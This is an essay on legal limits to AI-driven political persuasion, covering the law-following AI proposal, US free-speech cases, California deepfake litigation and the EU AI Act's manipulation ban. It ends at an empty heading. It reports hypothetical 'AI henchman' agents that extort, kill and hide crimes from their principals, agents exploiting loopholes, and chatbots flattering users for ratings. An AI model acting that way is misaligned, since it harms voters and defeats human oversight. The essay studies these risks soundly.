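# Lawful manipulation of public opinion by AI: what legal limits leave untouched and what could be done about it

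## What does a duty to obey the law require of an AI agent, and what does it leave free?

Lawful manipulation of public opinion by AI is the use of artificial intelligence to change what large numbers of people believe, want or do in politics, without breaking local law. Chatbots that answer voters' questions and writing assistants that suggest phrases can do this. So can AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves for a person or organisation, whom lawyers call the principal. An agent working for a campaign could look up voters, write to each one, and read and answer the replies, at all hours and for as many voters as the campaign could afford.

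Legal scholars who write about AI agents have worried a good deal about agents that hack, extort or defraud, and some want developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders. Such an agent would still be free to do most of what political campaigns do, since most attempts to change a voter's mind are legal, and rightly so. A narrower class, lawful but harmful influence, is troubling because it damages people's judgement, public debate or the fair distribution of political power.

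### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Influence is the widest term and covers any effect on what a person believes, wants or does. Suppose a city is about to vote on building a tram. A text reminding a resident that polls close at ten influences her if she would otherwise have forgotten. Rational persuasion is influence through honest reasons and evidence that she can weigh, as when a campaigner shows her the cost estimate and argues that the money would do more good spent on buses. Manipulation bypasses her awareness or judgement. A campaign might learn from her posts that her brother died in a road accident, then send her photographs of a tram crash on the anniversary of his death without telling her why it chose that day. Deception gives her a false belief, as when a leaflet shows the route running down her street although the plans place it a mile away. Coercion uses threats,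 such as her employer telling staff that anyone seen at a pro-tram rally will lose their job.

Coercing voters is a crime in most democracies, and many laws punish particular kinds of lie. Manipulation is harder to legislate against, because people who study it disagree about what is wrong with the anniversary message. The photographs are genuine. If the fault is concealment, adding a line explaining why she received them should fix it, but many people would say the message was still wrong. It is also hard to say that the fault is working on her grief and not her reason, because feelings can be reasonable. Fear of a tram makes sense if the tram is dangerous, and plenty of honest political speech is meant to make people angry or afraid. On some views, manipulation also requires an intention to manipulate, which would excuse a chatbot that flatters its users' opinions because flattery earned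 good ratings in training, though nobody planned this.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, counts such flattery among the subtler forms of manipulation that researchers now study. It adds that a person may want one thing in the moment and another after reflection, so a developer who trains a model to respect her autonomy has to choose between the two. It also warns policymakers that manipulation is hard to target precisely, and that limits on it would probably also curtail useful educational, emotional and commercial applications.

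### Three places to put a legal limit

A legal limit can apply to the people who use an AI system, the people who make it, or the system's own conduct. Limits on users and makers are familiar. If a campaign manager has an agent send forged letters in an opponent's name, the manager is responsible for the forgery, much as if an intern had sent them. A company that sells a dangerous product may owe damages to people the product injures, and a statute can require the company to test the product before selling it.

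The law hardly limits the agent's own conduct. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) says that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, treats an AI system like any other object that can cause harm. A self-driving car, for example, has no legal duties of its own, and courts have divided the blame among the driver, the company behind the driving system and others in the supply chain, based on what each did. Cullen O'Keefe, who directs research at the Institute for Law & AI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, write in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025) that telling an AI to follow the law is at present a bit like telling a cow or a rock to follow it. They would like to change this.

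### The law-following AI proposal

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and two co-authors make the full case for requiring AI agents to obey the law in *Law-Following AI* (*Fordham Law Review*, 2025). They consider agents more capable than any that existed when they wrote, able to do whatever a person can do at a computer as well as an expert could. They call such an agent loyal if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit and follows the principal's instructions. Loyalty alone doesn't determine what the agent does when the principal would gain from a crime.

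O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent that is loyal to its principal but has no duty to obey the law an AI henchman. It breaks the law whenever the expected benefits to its principal outweigh the consequences. It still keeps most laws most of the time, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit because being stopped would be far worse than arriving a few minutes late. O'Keefe and colleagues expect buyers to want henchmen if anyone sells them, because each built-in legal constraint makes it harder for the principal to get what they want. Henchmen would also make better criminals than people do. They would have no selfish reason to testify against the principal in exchange for a lighter sentence, and they might hide the crime even from the principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about it.

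Two invented cases show the danger. In the first, an agent joins an online group of cryptocurrency enthusiasts, picks out a sixteen-year-old whose holdings have just risen to over $100,000, and extorts $90,000 from him with fabricated pornography. In the second, set in 2032, a president is losing in several swing states and would do better against her opponent's running mate, so she secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill the opponent. They hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

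A law-following agent would refuse both jobs. In a slightly different version of the second case, the president's campaign rents commercial agents and has them talk to every wavering voter in the swing states for months, using true facts chosen to suit each listener's fears. The purpose is still to win an election she was losing, but the law-following agent would very likely accept this job.

An AI agent can obey the law only if some law applies to it, so O'Keefe and colleagues propose that legal systems treat AI agents as "legal actors". The law would attribute an agent's acts to the agent itself and impose duties on it, without having to grant it any rights. They argue that the law already separates rights from duties, since children have rights but fewer duties than adults. The preprint of *Law-Following AI* (2025) answers the objection that a tool cannot have duties with the example of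 a knife. We blame the stabber for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to murder with it, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

Many offences also require a state of mind, such as knowledge or intent, and whether software has mental states is disputed. The preprint describes several ways to handle this. Courts could infer intent from the principal's instructions, the training methods or the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Or the law could drop the mental element and require only that the agent did the forbidden thing, such as making a false statement while trying to obtain someone's property.

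O'Keefe and colleagues also want developers to build AI agents that refuse illegal orders, rather than rely on penalties after the event, because fines and prison do little to software and various immunities protect governments from lawsuits. They borrow from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig the idea that the design of a thing can regulate behaviour as a law does, just as a speed bump slows drivers without any fine. In sensitive settings, somebody would have to show that the agent refuses illegal orders before putting it to use. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, has long had a similar rule that an agent need obey only lawful instructions. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an independent analysis, identifies this orthodox doctrine as the basis of the proposal.

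Earlier writers doubted that AI could be made to follow the law, because they assumed that programmers would have to translate statutes into code. Language models can read statutes directly. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks from 2023, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 per cent of the time, though models recalled the right rule in only 59.2 per cent of cases. These figures are old, and the argument relies on models continuing to improve.

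The core of the duty is to obey central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and none of its proponents wants it to cover every law. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting an agent run some legal risk in doubtful cases. They argue for the duty most strongly where agents would exercise government power, in policing, prosecution or prisons. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan say they have no strong opinions about agents that work for private principals. They think it obviously better that such agents follow the law, but they don't go so far as to say that private actors should be forbidden to use agents that don't.

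That reservation is a large one for political persuasion, because parties, lobby groups and companies are mostly private principals. Constitutional law also mainly restrains governments, so criminal law and the basic torts are the only parts of the core left for a campaign's agent.

### Lawful harm in the proposal

O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that obeying the law makes an agent good. They say that alignment to law may not always prove satisfactory, that it need not be the only constraint, and that agents may do their own moral reasoning. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan write that nobody thinks the law is "a complete guide to moral behavior". The article also predicts that AI agents will probably need new laws over time. It suggests that courts might cancel the legal effects of an agent's lawful but objectionable conduct, as they already do when they release a deceived party from a contract.

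According to the most relevant of the preprint's open research questions, law-following agents will have strong incentives to find legal ways to reach their goals. They may find gaps in the law that lawmakers would want to close if they knew of them, and exploit those gaps before anyone closes them. An agent that can find the applicable law can also find what the law doesn't cover. The published article omits this question and another about whether the First Amendment, the US constitution's free speech guarantee, would limit a ban on agents advising people how to break the law.

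In a footnote to the published version, however, O'Keefe and colleagues write that law-following constraints "would solve most of the problems that value-alignment aims to solve". Value-alignment here means giving an AI system ethical limits beyond its user's wishes, usually ones the developer has chosen. The claim is plausible for hacking and extortion but much less so for persuasion, and they give no argument that it holds there. Their clearest example of an agent that persuades is one that commits fraud by repeatedly pressing a vulnerable person to send money to its principal. They do not discuss lawful persuasion of the public.

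### Why the duty passes over most persuasion

In a free society people may do whatever the law does not forbid, and a law-following agent inherits that freedom on its principal's behalf. The agent is loyal to its principal by default, so where it finds no prohibition it has no legal ground for refusing, and in practice it goes ahead. Respondeat superior, the doctrine that makes an employer liable for an employee's wrongs, does not help either. Some scholars would use it to hold principals liable for their AI agents, but as O'Keefe and colleagues point out, it applies only when the employee has committed a tort, so a principal would not be liable under it for an agent's lawful conduct.

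*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that AI systems might learn to comply with the wording of rules while defeating their purpose. One remedy it considers is building agents that reason about law in the ways lawyers accept. This would prevent some evasions. An agent that understood why fraud is an offence might decline to mislead a pensioner with a string of technically true sentences. But if no legislature has made a rule about sending grieving people photographs of tram crashes, the agent has no legal purpose to consult.

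Existing rules typically require a claimant or prosecutor to prove several elements, such as a false statement of fact, a guilty state of mind, an identifiable victim and provable damage. Persuasion that lacks an element a rule requires falls outside that rule. The swing-state agents in the earlier example chose their facts carefully, but the facts were true. They intended to win votes, which is the ordinary aim of a campaign, and they didn't name or defame anyone. A voter who changed her mind would struggle to prove that the messages were the cause or to put a figure on her loss, and the secret ballot keeps everyone else from knowing how she voted.

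The workaround for mental states removes only one of these hurdles. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate it with a deceptive business practice offence, which consists of making a false or misleading written statement in order to obtain property. Even without the requirement of knowledge or recklessness, the statement must still be false or misleading, and its purpose must still be to obtain property. An accurate message meant to influence a vote meets neither condition.

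Scale is a separate problem, because a rule that examines one act at a time would miss the combined effect of many. Suppose an agent talks to two million people and changes the vote of one in two hundred. That moves ten thousand votes, enough to decide a close race, but a lawyer who read any single conversation would find a polite exchange about taxes. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes conduct of this type as rapid small decisions that are "individually benign but collectively destructive", and argues that compliance with existing human law may not steer very large numbers of agents towards good behaviour generally. It quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier's fear that the most dangerous actions of AI might escape human comprehension, so that nobody would realise they were happening. Neither the example nor Schneier's fear is evidence that such shifts occur.

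Many small harms can together break the law if a legislature or regulator has limited their total. For example, a factory can break a pollution limit even if no single puff of smoke hurt anyone, because it is required to measure its emissions and keep the total under the limit. But there is no agreed unit for measuring persuasion, and it is far from obvious what the permitted total would be.

The last reason is that most of the rules that bear on political persuasion date from a time when persuading someone in conversation took another person's time. A campaign could print a million leaflets, but it could not hold a million long conversations. This practical limit partly served the purpose of a legal one, so legislators had little reason to consider what would happen without it.

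Human workers may also refuse work they think is wrong. In the preprint, O'Keefe and colleagues observe that a would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials who may refuse to go along, and that replacing them with loyal machines removes this safeguard. Similarly, a canvasser who finds a script distasteful can decline to use it, tone it down on the doorstep, or tell a journalist, whether or not the script is legal. A law-following agent restores the soldier's refusal of an unlawful order but not the canvasser's refusal of a lawful one. If agents reliably decline to bribe officials or forge ballots, principals who want political results may even shift more of their money to the lawful methods that agents will carry out, though this is conjecture.

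### Is the gap a merit?

Many people would say this is right, because in a democracy elected legislatures decide what to forbid, and a machine that refused lawful political work would be making law without a mandate. O'Keefe and colleagues make most of this argument. In a republic, they say, the law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. People widely agree on where to find it, and unlike ethics, it has courts to settle disputes about what it means. They also describe AI developers, in a phrase from the investor Marc Andreessen, as a "very narrow slice of the global population". In early 2024, they recall, Google's Gemini image generator, tuned to show a diverse range of people, produced racially diverse German soldiers of 1943, and many people concluded that the company's employees had built their politics into the product.

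The worry is greater with persuasion because manipulation is so hard to define. An agent told to refuse manipulative requests would apply somebody's contested view of manipulation to the speech of every party that used it. A developer with a large share of the market could tilt an election without noticing, by being stricter about appeals to fear of immigration than about appeals to fear of climate change, or the reverse. That would itself be lawful influence over public opinion, and much more concentrated than a campaign's.

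A legislature's silence about a practice counts as a decision to allow it only if the legislature could have foreseen the practice. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* argues more generally that laws written for people and their organisations may be inadequate for actions that are harmless when a human takes them but "socially noxious" when a system of superhuman intellect, speed or scale does. A campaign volunteer is better at her work if she remembers what frightens each of her neighbours. When one principal uses an AI system to do the same for an entire electorate, it is arguably a different kind of practice, and one that no parliament has voted to allow.

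One limit of this reply is that some of the law's silence is deliberate. Legislatures saw radio, television, bulk mail and targeted online advertising arrive, and they often chose to leave political persuasion alone. In the United States, free speech doctrine would have blocked most restrictions anyway. Even where the silence is accidental, the more natural inference is that lawmakers should reconsider the question, not that the agent should fill the gap. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect lawmakers to respond when they write of new laws.

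The objection seems weakest when applied to persuasion. The case for deferring to law rests on how laws come about. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a judicial opinion that describes laws as "the product of widespread social consensus". If agents use a loophole in the tax code, voters and their representatives can notice it and close it. Mass influence on opinion differs from every other gap in the law because it acts on the voters themselves, and so on the process that would close the gap. Those who gain most from the gap would have the best means of persuading the public to leave it open.

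## Why does United States law protect most political persuasion?

The First Amendment bars federal, state and local governments from abridging "the freedom of speech", which limits their power to restrict even harmful persuasion. Judges give political speech the strongest protection, reasoning that a government chosen by voters should not control what those voters hear. The amendment does not bind private companies, so an AI developer may refuse political work that no American legislature could forbid.

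### How courts test a limit on speech

Courts are much stricter with laws that are content-based, meaning that they apply to speech because of its topic or message. A city that bans all loudspeakers after ten at night is regulating noise, but if it bans only those used to discuss elections, it is regulating content, and a court will apply strict scrutiny. The government then has to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve it. Few laws meet this test, and a law that takes sides, for example by punishing attacks on a candidate but not praise, is even less likely to meet it.

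A legislature can't avoid this test by classifying persuasion as conduct. A California statute that took effect in January 2025 forbids employers to punish staff who skip meetings about the employer's political or religious opinions. California argued that the statute regulated conduct, but in 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that argument and kept the statute on hold, according to The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Keeps California’s “Captive Audience” Meeting Ban on Hold*. The judges reasoned that the statute applied only when an employer gave an opinion about politics or religion. A ban on manipulative political conversations by AI agents would have the same weakness. Courts apply a less strict test to rules that restrict a technique regardless of subject, which is one reason governments can restrict automated phone calls.

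Four Supreme Court decisions protect most of what a campaign's AI agent would do. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about having won military medals, and it refused to treat false statements as a general exception to free speech. No opinion won a majority, and two of the six justices who voted against the law would have used a more lenient test than strict scrutiny. A carefully drawn law against a specific, harmful lie may therefore be constitutional.

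*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) concerned a woman who handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax before a local vote on it. The Court held that Ohio could not ban anonymous campaign literature of this kind.

In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court held that government may not limit what corporations and unions spend on political speech independently of candidates. It had already protected corporate spending on ballot measures in 1978. A court would probably treat a cap on how many voters an AI agent may talk to much like a cap on spending. In *Citizens United*, the Court also upheld rules requiring political spenders to identify themselves, so a legislature has more room to require disclosure than to limit persuasion.

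*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how large social media platforms remove and rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority reasoned that a platform makes protected editorial choices when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards. On that reasoning, a platform that deliberately favoured one party in its feed would be exercising a First Amendment right, as a partisan newspaper does.

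### What stays unlawful

Fraud and defamation have never had this protection. Fraud requires a knowing falsehood that causes a loss to someone who relies on it. A campaign commits fraud if it invents a sick child to raise donations, but not if it invents an economic forecast to win votes. Defamation requires a false statement of fact that damages an identifiable person's reputation. A politician who sues must also show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

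States can also punish lies about how to vote. A court can penalise someone for lying about an election date without judging a political argument, because each election has one correct date. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt a state's power to ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. California makes it a misdemeanour to knowingly give voters a wrong election date with intent to deceive.

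Other rules depend on where the money comes from or how the message is delivered. Federal law bars foreign nationals from spending on American elections. The Federal Election Commission has read that ban as covering votes on candidates but not on ballot measures, though California's own ban does cover measures. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that a cloned voice counts as an artificial voice under a 1991 statute that requires the recipient's consent for automated calls to mobile phones.

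The FCC's ruling came less than three weeks after the best-known American case. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary of 23 January 2024, thousands of voters answered calls that used AI to imitate President Joe Biden's voice. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that the voice used his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey". Prosecutors alleged that it also suggested that voting in the primary would prevent people from voting in November.

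Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, admitted arranging the calls. Prosecutors charged him with impersonating a candidate and with voter suppression, which carries three and a half to seven years in prison. He denied suppressing turnout, pointing out that Biden had won easily as a write-in candidate (Fortune, 2024). In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every charge (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). Jurors give no reasons and their verdicts set no precedent, so the acquittal did not change the law, but it shows how hard it can be to convict even a defendant who admits arranging the calls.

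Regulators had more success. In its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which prohibits falsifying the caller's number with intent to cause harm. Lingo Telecom, the company that transmitted the calls, agreed to pay another $1 million, according to WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024). The Truth in Caller ID Act would not have applied to Kramer if he had displayed his own number, regardless of what the voice told voters.

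### California's deepfake laws in court

Several states have tried to go further and restrict political deepfakes, realistic fake recordings of candidates or officials. The leading case is *Kohls v. Bonta*. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire under the name Mr Reagan, cloned the voice of presidential candidate Kamala Harris for a mock advertisement in which she calls herself "a deep state puppet". He put the word "parody" in the title. Elon Musk reposted the video and it passed 100 million views, according to an appeal brief from Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), a legal group on the challengers' side. California Governor Gavin Newsom said the video should be illegal, and on 17 September he signed two bills, AB 2839 and AB 2655.

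AB 2839 applied to people who made or shared deepfake audio or video that a reasonable person would take for real and that was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to undermine confidence in an election result. Anyone who received such material could sue. Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked the law in October 2024, writing that most of it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel" (quoted in Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*). He blocked it permanently on 29 August 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

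Mendez agreed that California has a compelling interest in honest elections and accepted its evidence that deepfakes put them at risk. The challengers' expert had called that concern speculative, and the state's own expert had conceded that research on how political deepfakes affect viewers is limited. But California lost because of how it had written the law, AB 2839, which singled out speech by topic. The law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one, and it let candidates and broadcasters post labelled fakes that other people could not. It also went well beyond defamation and fraud, because it didn't require proof that a fake had fooled or injured anyone.

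Mendez held that California had milder measures available. People can already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy, the state could pay for public education about AI, and other speakers can check facts and reply. Satirists could avoid liability by adding a label, but he found that a label of the required size would often fill the screen and "kill the joke". He also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might lose her some voters and win her others, so nobody could know in advance whether it would harm her prospects. At the hearing, the state's lawyer took no position on whether the Harris video broke the law.

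He thought a narrower statute might survive if it covered only demonstrable falsehoods about the time, date, place or manner of voting, or false speech that actually interferes with or intimidates voters. Neither version would affect persuasion with true facts. Even AB 2839 as passed covered only sound and pictures, so it would not have restricted what a chatbot wrote about a candidate.

The argument from counter-speech fits a public video better than a private chat. When a fake spreads on X, opponents can see it and post a correction, and Mendez cited evidence about the crowd-written notes that X attaches to misleading posts. Nobody else sees what an AI agent tells a voter in a private chat. A court reviewing a law on private, automated persuasion might therefore find counter-speech a poor substitute for regulation. The state would still have to write a rule that did not discriminate between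 messages and was clear enough for people to obey, and manipulation is much harder to define than a fake recording.

AB 2655 applied to online platforms with at least a million Californian users. They had to let Californians report deepfakes, respond to each report within 36 hours, and take no more than 72 hours to remove or label anything that met the law's definition. The duty to remove began 120 days before an election. A legislative committee had warned that platforms would need to know what every candidate had actually said, including write-in candidates in small towns. The law's challengers counted at least 866 candidates for the 2026 elections. Since the law penalised platforms for leaving prohibited deepfakes up but not for taking down lawful speech, a cautious platform would have removed lawful speech too.

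X Corp. and the video site Rumble sued, and on 20 August 2025 Mendez ruled for them in the district court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025). He held that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, overrides AB 2655. Section 230 shields online services from liability as publishers of what their users post, and deciding what to remove or label is part of a publisher's role. In this ruling, he did not decide whether AB 2655 violates the First Amendment.

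An example in X Corp.'s appeal brief, from the law firm Cahill (2026), shows how soon a rule against deception has to deal with selective truth. During the 2024 campaign, an account called Kamala HQ posted a five-second clip in which JD Vance, the Republican candidate for vice-president, says that Democrats want to attack Republicans as anti-union and "sometimes the shoe fits". The clip stops just before he adds "but not me and not Donald Trump". It leaves a misleading impression even though every word in it is genuine. X Corp. asks in the brief how a platform was supposed to classify it.

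California appealed on 19 September 2025. As of 21 August 2026, the timeline that Kohls's lawyers maintain in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) listed briefs filed in January and March 2026 but no decision. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom (2026) filed a joint brief against AB 2655. Kohls and the other satirists had temporarily dropped their free speech claims in return for the state's promise not to enforce AB 2655 against online services. That promise lapses if the Ninth Circuit vacates the judgment, and the courts would then have to decide the constitutional question.

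The permanent injunction on AB 2839 protects only the named plaintiffs, but another court has used similar reasoning. In late January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park blocked a similar Hawaii law, Act 191, as The Christian Post's *Court sides with The Babylon Bee, blocks Hawaii anti-deepfake law* reports. She held that the law discriminated by content and speaker, that its compulsory disclaimer would alter the satirists' message, and that Hawaii had not shown existing laws to be inadequate. Both judges sit in trial courts within the Ninth Circuit, and neither ruling binds courts elsewhere.

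### Is AI output speech at all?

Kohls made a video with AI and published it himself, so nobody doubted that there was a speaker. The case is harder when an AI system talks to voters on its own, because its output may not count as protected speech if nobody is speaking.

A federal trial judge in Florida came close to this question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued the maker of a chatbot app after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case proceed. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", but she did not rule that it is not speech. She found that the company had failed to explain why words that a language model strings together should count as speech. The parties later settled.

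Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, argues that Conway was wrong. His best argument rests on the audience's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the American who was sent a Chinese magazine, regardless of what rights its publisher had. If a reader's rights are enough, it doesn't matter that a chatbot has none. A government couldn't avoid this problem by regulating the chatbot's maker instead. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court refused to make a bookseller liable for the contents of every book he stocked, because he would have stocked fewer books and so limited what his customers could read.

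Barthold adds that an AI company exercises editorial control when it selects training data, sets objectives and designs guardrails, so *Moody* would cover those choices. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, also holds that the First Amendment protects AI output.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, instead argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody with rights is speaking when an AI system answers a question. In his view, the system has no constitutional rights, its developer built it to produce almost any text without meaning to communicate any particular answer, and the user does not author the reply. He thinks listeners' interest in receiving the output justifies only a weaker protection, which would leave room for safety laws.

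Thayer (2026) makes a related argument in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He emphasises that the majority in *Moody* did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online. Because chatbots mostly respond to prompts, he expects courts to protect them less. However, his proposals concern children and consist of compulsory accounts, age checks, parental controls and transparency. He advises legislators to avoid content-based restrictions, which would include a rule about political persuasion.

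Courts have not settled even the older question of whether personalised feeds are speech. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit questioned whether they are but did not decide, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. A California trial judge has ruled that platforms' algorithms are not protected expression, and that ruling is under appeal. In *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a commentary on the California ruling, the firm asks whether a platform feature that generates new material might lose both Section 230 immunity and First Amendment protection.

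This dispute matters less for political campaigns than one might expect, because a campaign that approves a text written with AI is the speaker, just as if it had hired a copywriter. The case is harder when an AI agent writes a million different replies that nobody at the campaign reads. Salib's reasoning suggests that no human communicates those replies. But a court could find that the campaign chose its message when it wrote the agent's instructions, much as a platform sets standards and lets software apply them. A court seems more likely to take this view if the instructions are specific than if the campaign only tells the agent to win. If courts fully accepted Salib's argument, a legislature could try to outlaw such persuasion, but the rulings themselves would not outlaw any.

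### An agent told to win a ballot measure

Suppose a landlords' association gives an AI agent a budget and tells it to defeat a California ballot measure that would cap rent increases. The table sorts nine things the agent might do.

| What the agent does | Status | Rule that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tells voters only the true facts that count against the cap | Lawful | The First Amendment fully protects true political speech |
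| Holds a million written conversations online, each tailored to the voter | Lawful | No statute limits the number, and *Citizens United* protects the spending |
| Claims falsely that a similar cap emptied half the flats in another city | Lawful | *Alvarez*; the claim defames nobody and obtains no property |
| Gives tenants a false polling date, in order to deceive them | Unlawful | California's ban on deceiving voters about election dates |
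| Calls mobile phones in the governor's cloned voice, without consent | Unlawful | Federal robocall law, as the FCC reads it |
| Posts an online video with the governor's cloned voice | Unsettled | AB 2839 may not cover it or survive; the governor might sue over the use of her voice |
| Runs accounts for 5,000 invented tenants who oppose the cap | Unsettled | California's bot law, set against *McIntyre* and *Alvarez* |
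| Accuses the measure's author of taking bribes, which the association knows to be false | Unlawful | Defamation |
| Spends a foreign company's money on the campaign | Unlawful | California's ban on foreign spending on ballot measures |

A law-following agent would refuse the four unlawful jobs and do the three lawful ones. Whether it did the other two would depend on how much legal risk its developer allowed. If an ordinary agent did something unlawful, a court would look for a person to hold responsible. *9th circuit*, a collection of Techdirt posts by Masnick, Cushing and colleagues, describes an August 2026 Ninth Circuit ruling on the federal hacking statute. The judges held that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" that the statute forbids.

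Many readers will be surprised that the list includes the false claim about another city's flats. It is legally safer to lie about a ballot measure than about a candidate, because a measure has no reputation for defamation law to protect. Minnesota once made it a crime to knowingly spread false statements about ballot questions, but a federal appeals court struck that law down in 2014. That decision does not bind courts in California, but *Alvarez* supports the same conclusion. The association's opponents would have to rebut the claim themselves, and they might not learn that the agent was making it.

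The legal status of the cloned voice depends on the medium. A call to a mobile phone is unlawful if the recipient hasn't consented to it, whether or not the message misled anyone. An online video would have to fall under AB 2839, which concerns harm to candidates and to confidence in election results. A video in which a governor appears to oppose a rent cap may do neither kind of harm. She would have a better claim if the video damaged her reputation, or if a court accepted that the association had taken her voice without permission.

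The invented tenants are the hardest case to decide. A 2018 California statute forbids using a bot online to influence a vote if the user intends to mislead people about its artificial identity and deceive them about the content of its messages. Disclosing that the account is a bot removes the liability. The association could cite *McIntyre*, but that case involved a real resident who left her name off a leaflet, and these tenants do not exist. *Alvarez* might help it more, since that case also involved a man who lied about who he was. California would reply that 5,000 fictitious neighbours mislead voters about how many people share an opinion. Voters have no practical way to check that, and the state could cure the deception by requiring a one-line label, without restricting the argument.

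## What do European and British rules forbid, and what do they leave lawful?

European legislatures have more room to restrict political speech than American ones. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the United Kingdom and every member of the European Union, protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that have a basis in law and are necessary in a democratic society. Judges weigh a restriction against its purpose, so they can uphold a law even if it singles out political speech. The EU has used some of this room to ban manipulation by AI in general terms, in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, its main statute on artificial intelligence. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Its conditions exclude most political persuasion, although on a first reading it seems to cover much of what American law protects.

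### The ban on manipulative AI

The ban applies to anyone who sells, deploys or uses an AI system, but only if all of its conditions are met. The system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. It must do this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided. The result must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to somebody. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

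The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the EU's executive interprets each condition. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they are the obvious starting point for the national regulators who enforce the ban. The Commission wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly, partly because breaches carry the Act's highest fines.

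If an AI system sent the anti-tram campaign's anniversary message, with its crash photographs, to the grieving resident of a European city, the technique would probably count as manipulative. The Commission describes manipulative techniques as ones that aim to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances. One of its examples is a system that uses someone's personal data to write them highly persuasive messages. Using genuine photographs wouldn't help the campaign, since the Court of Justice has held in consumer cases that accurate information can still mislead if its presentation distorts a decision.

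The guidelines also cover manipulation that nobody planned. A system may have learned to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulative answers earned good ratings, so a chatbot that flatters its users' opinions could in principle be covered. However, the Commission excludes manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider took suitable precautions. It also tends to excuse false statements that a model makes up by accident, unless the system was built or deployed for a sensitive setting such as an election.

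Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI that exploits people's age, disability or social and economic situation, a list that does not include grief. The Commission says loneliness and grievances fall outside this ban because anyone may experience them, although exploiting them may still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

The Commission draws on consumer law to interpret material distortion. A regulator has to prove only that the technique was likely to change people's behaviour, not that it did, so the secret ballot is less of an obstacle. The regulator would normally consider how an average member of the target group would react, but it may consider a particular person if the message was highly personalised.

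Even so, the effect must be substantial. The Commission counts interference with how people form opinions and beliefs, but the text of the Act also requires a decision, such as a vote, that the person would not otherwise have taken. Coming to like a party slightly more may not count as a decision. An agent that changes one vote in two hundred also does not change the average listener's vote.

The guidelines exclude "lawful persuasion", which the Commission describes as influence that appeals to reason and emotions, gives accurate and relevant information, explains what the AI system is for, and leaves people able to judge for themselves. Consent and compliance with data protection law count in its favour. Few political campaigns would satisfy the whole description. The Commission adds that persuasion aligns the interests of both sides, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator at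 the other person's expense. This distinction makes some sense for a shop and its customers but is hard to apply to a political party and a voter, who may disagree about what would benefit the voter.

A campaign that doesn't fit this description can still be lawful, because the ban also doesn't cover manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm. One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Most disputes about political persuasion would therefore be about whether it is likely to cause significant harm.

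### Could a changed vote be a significant harm?

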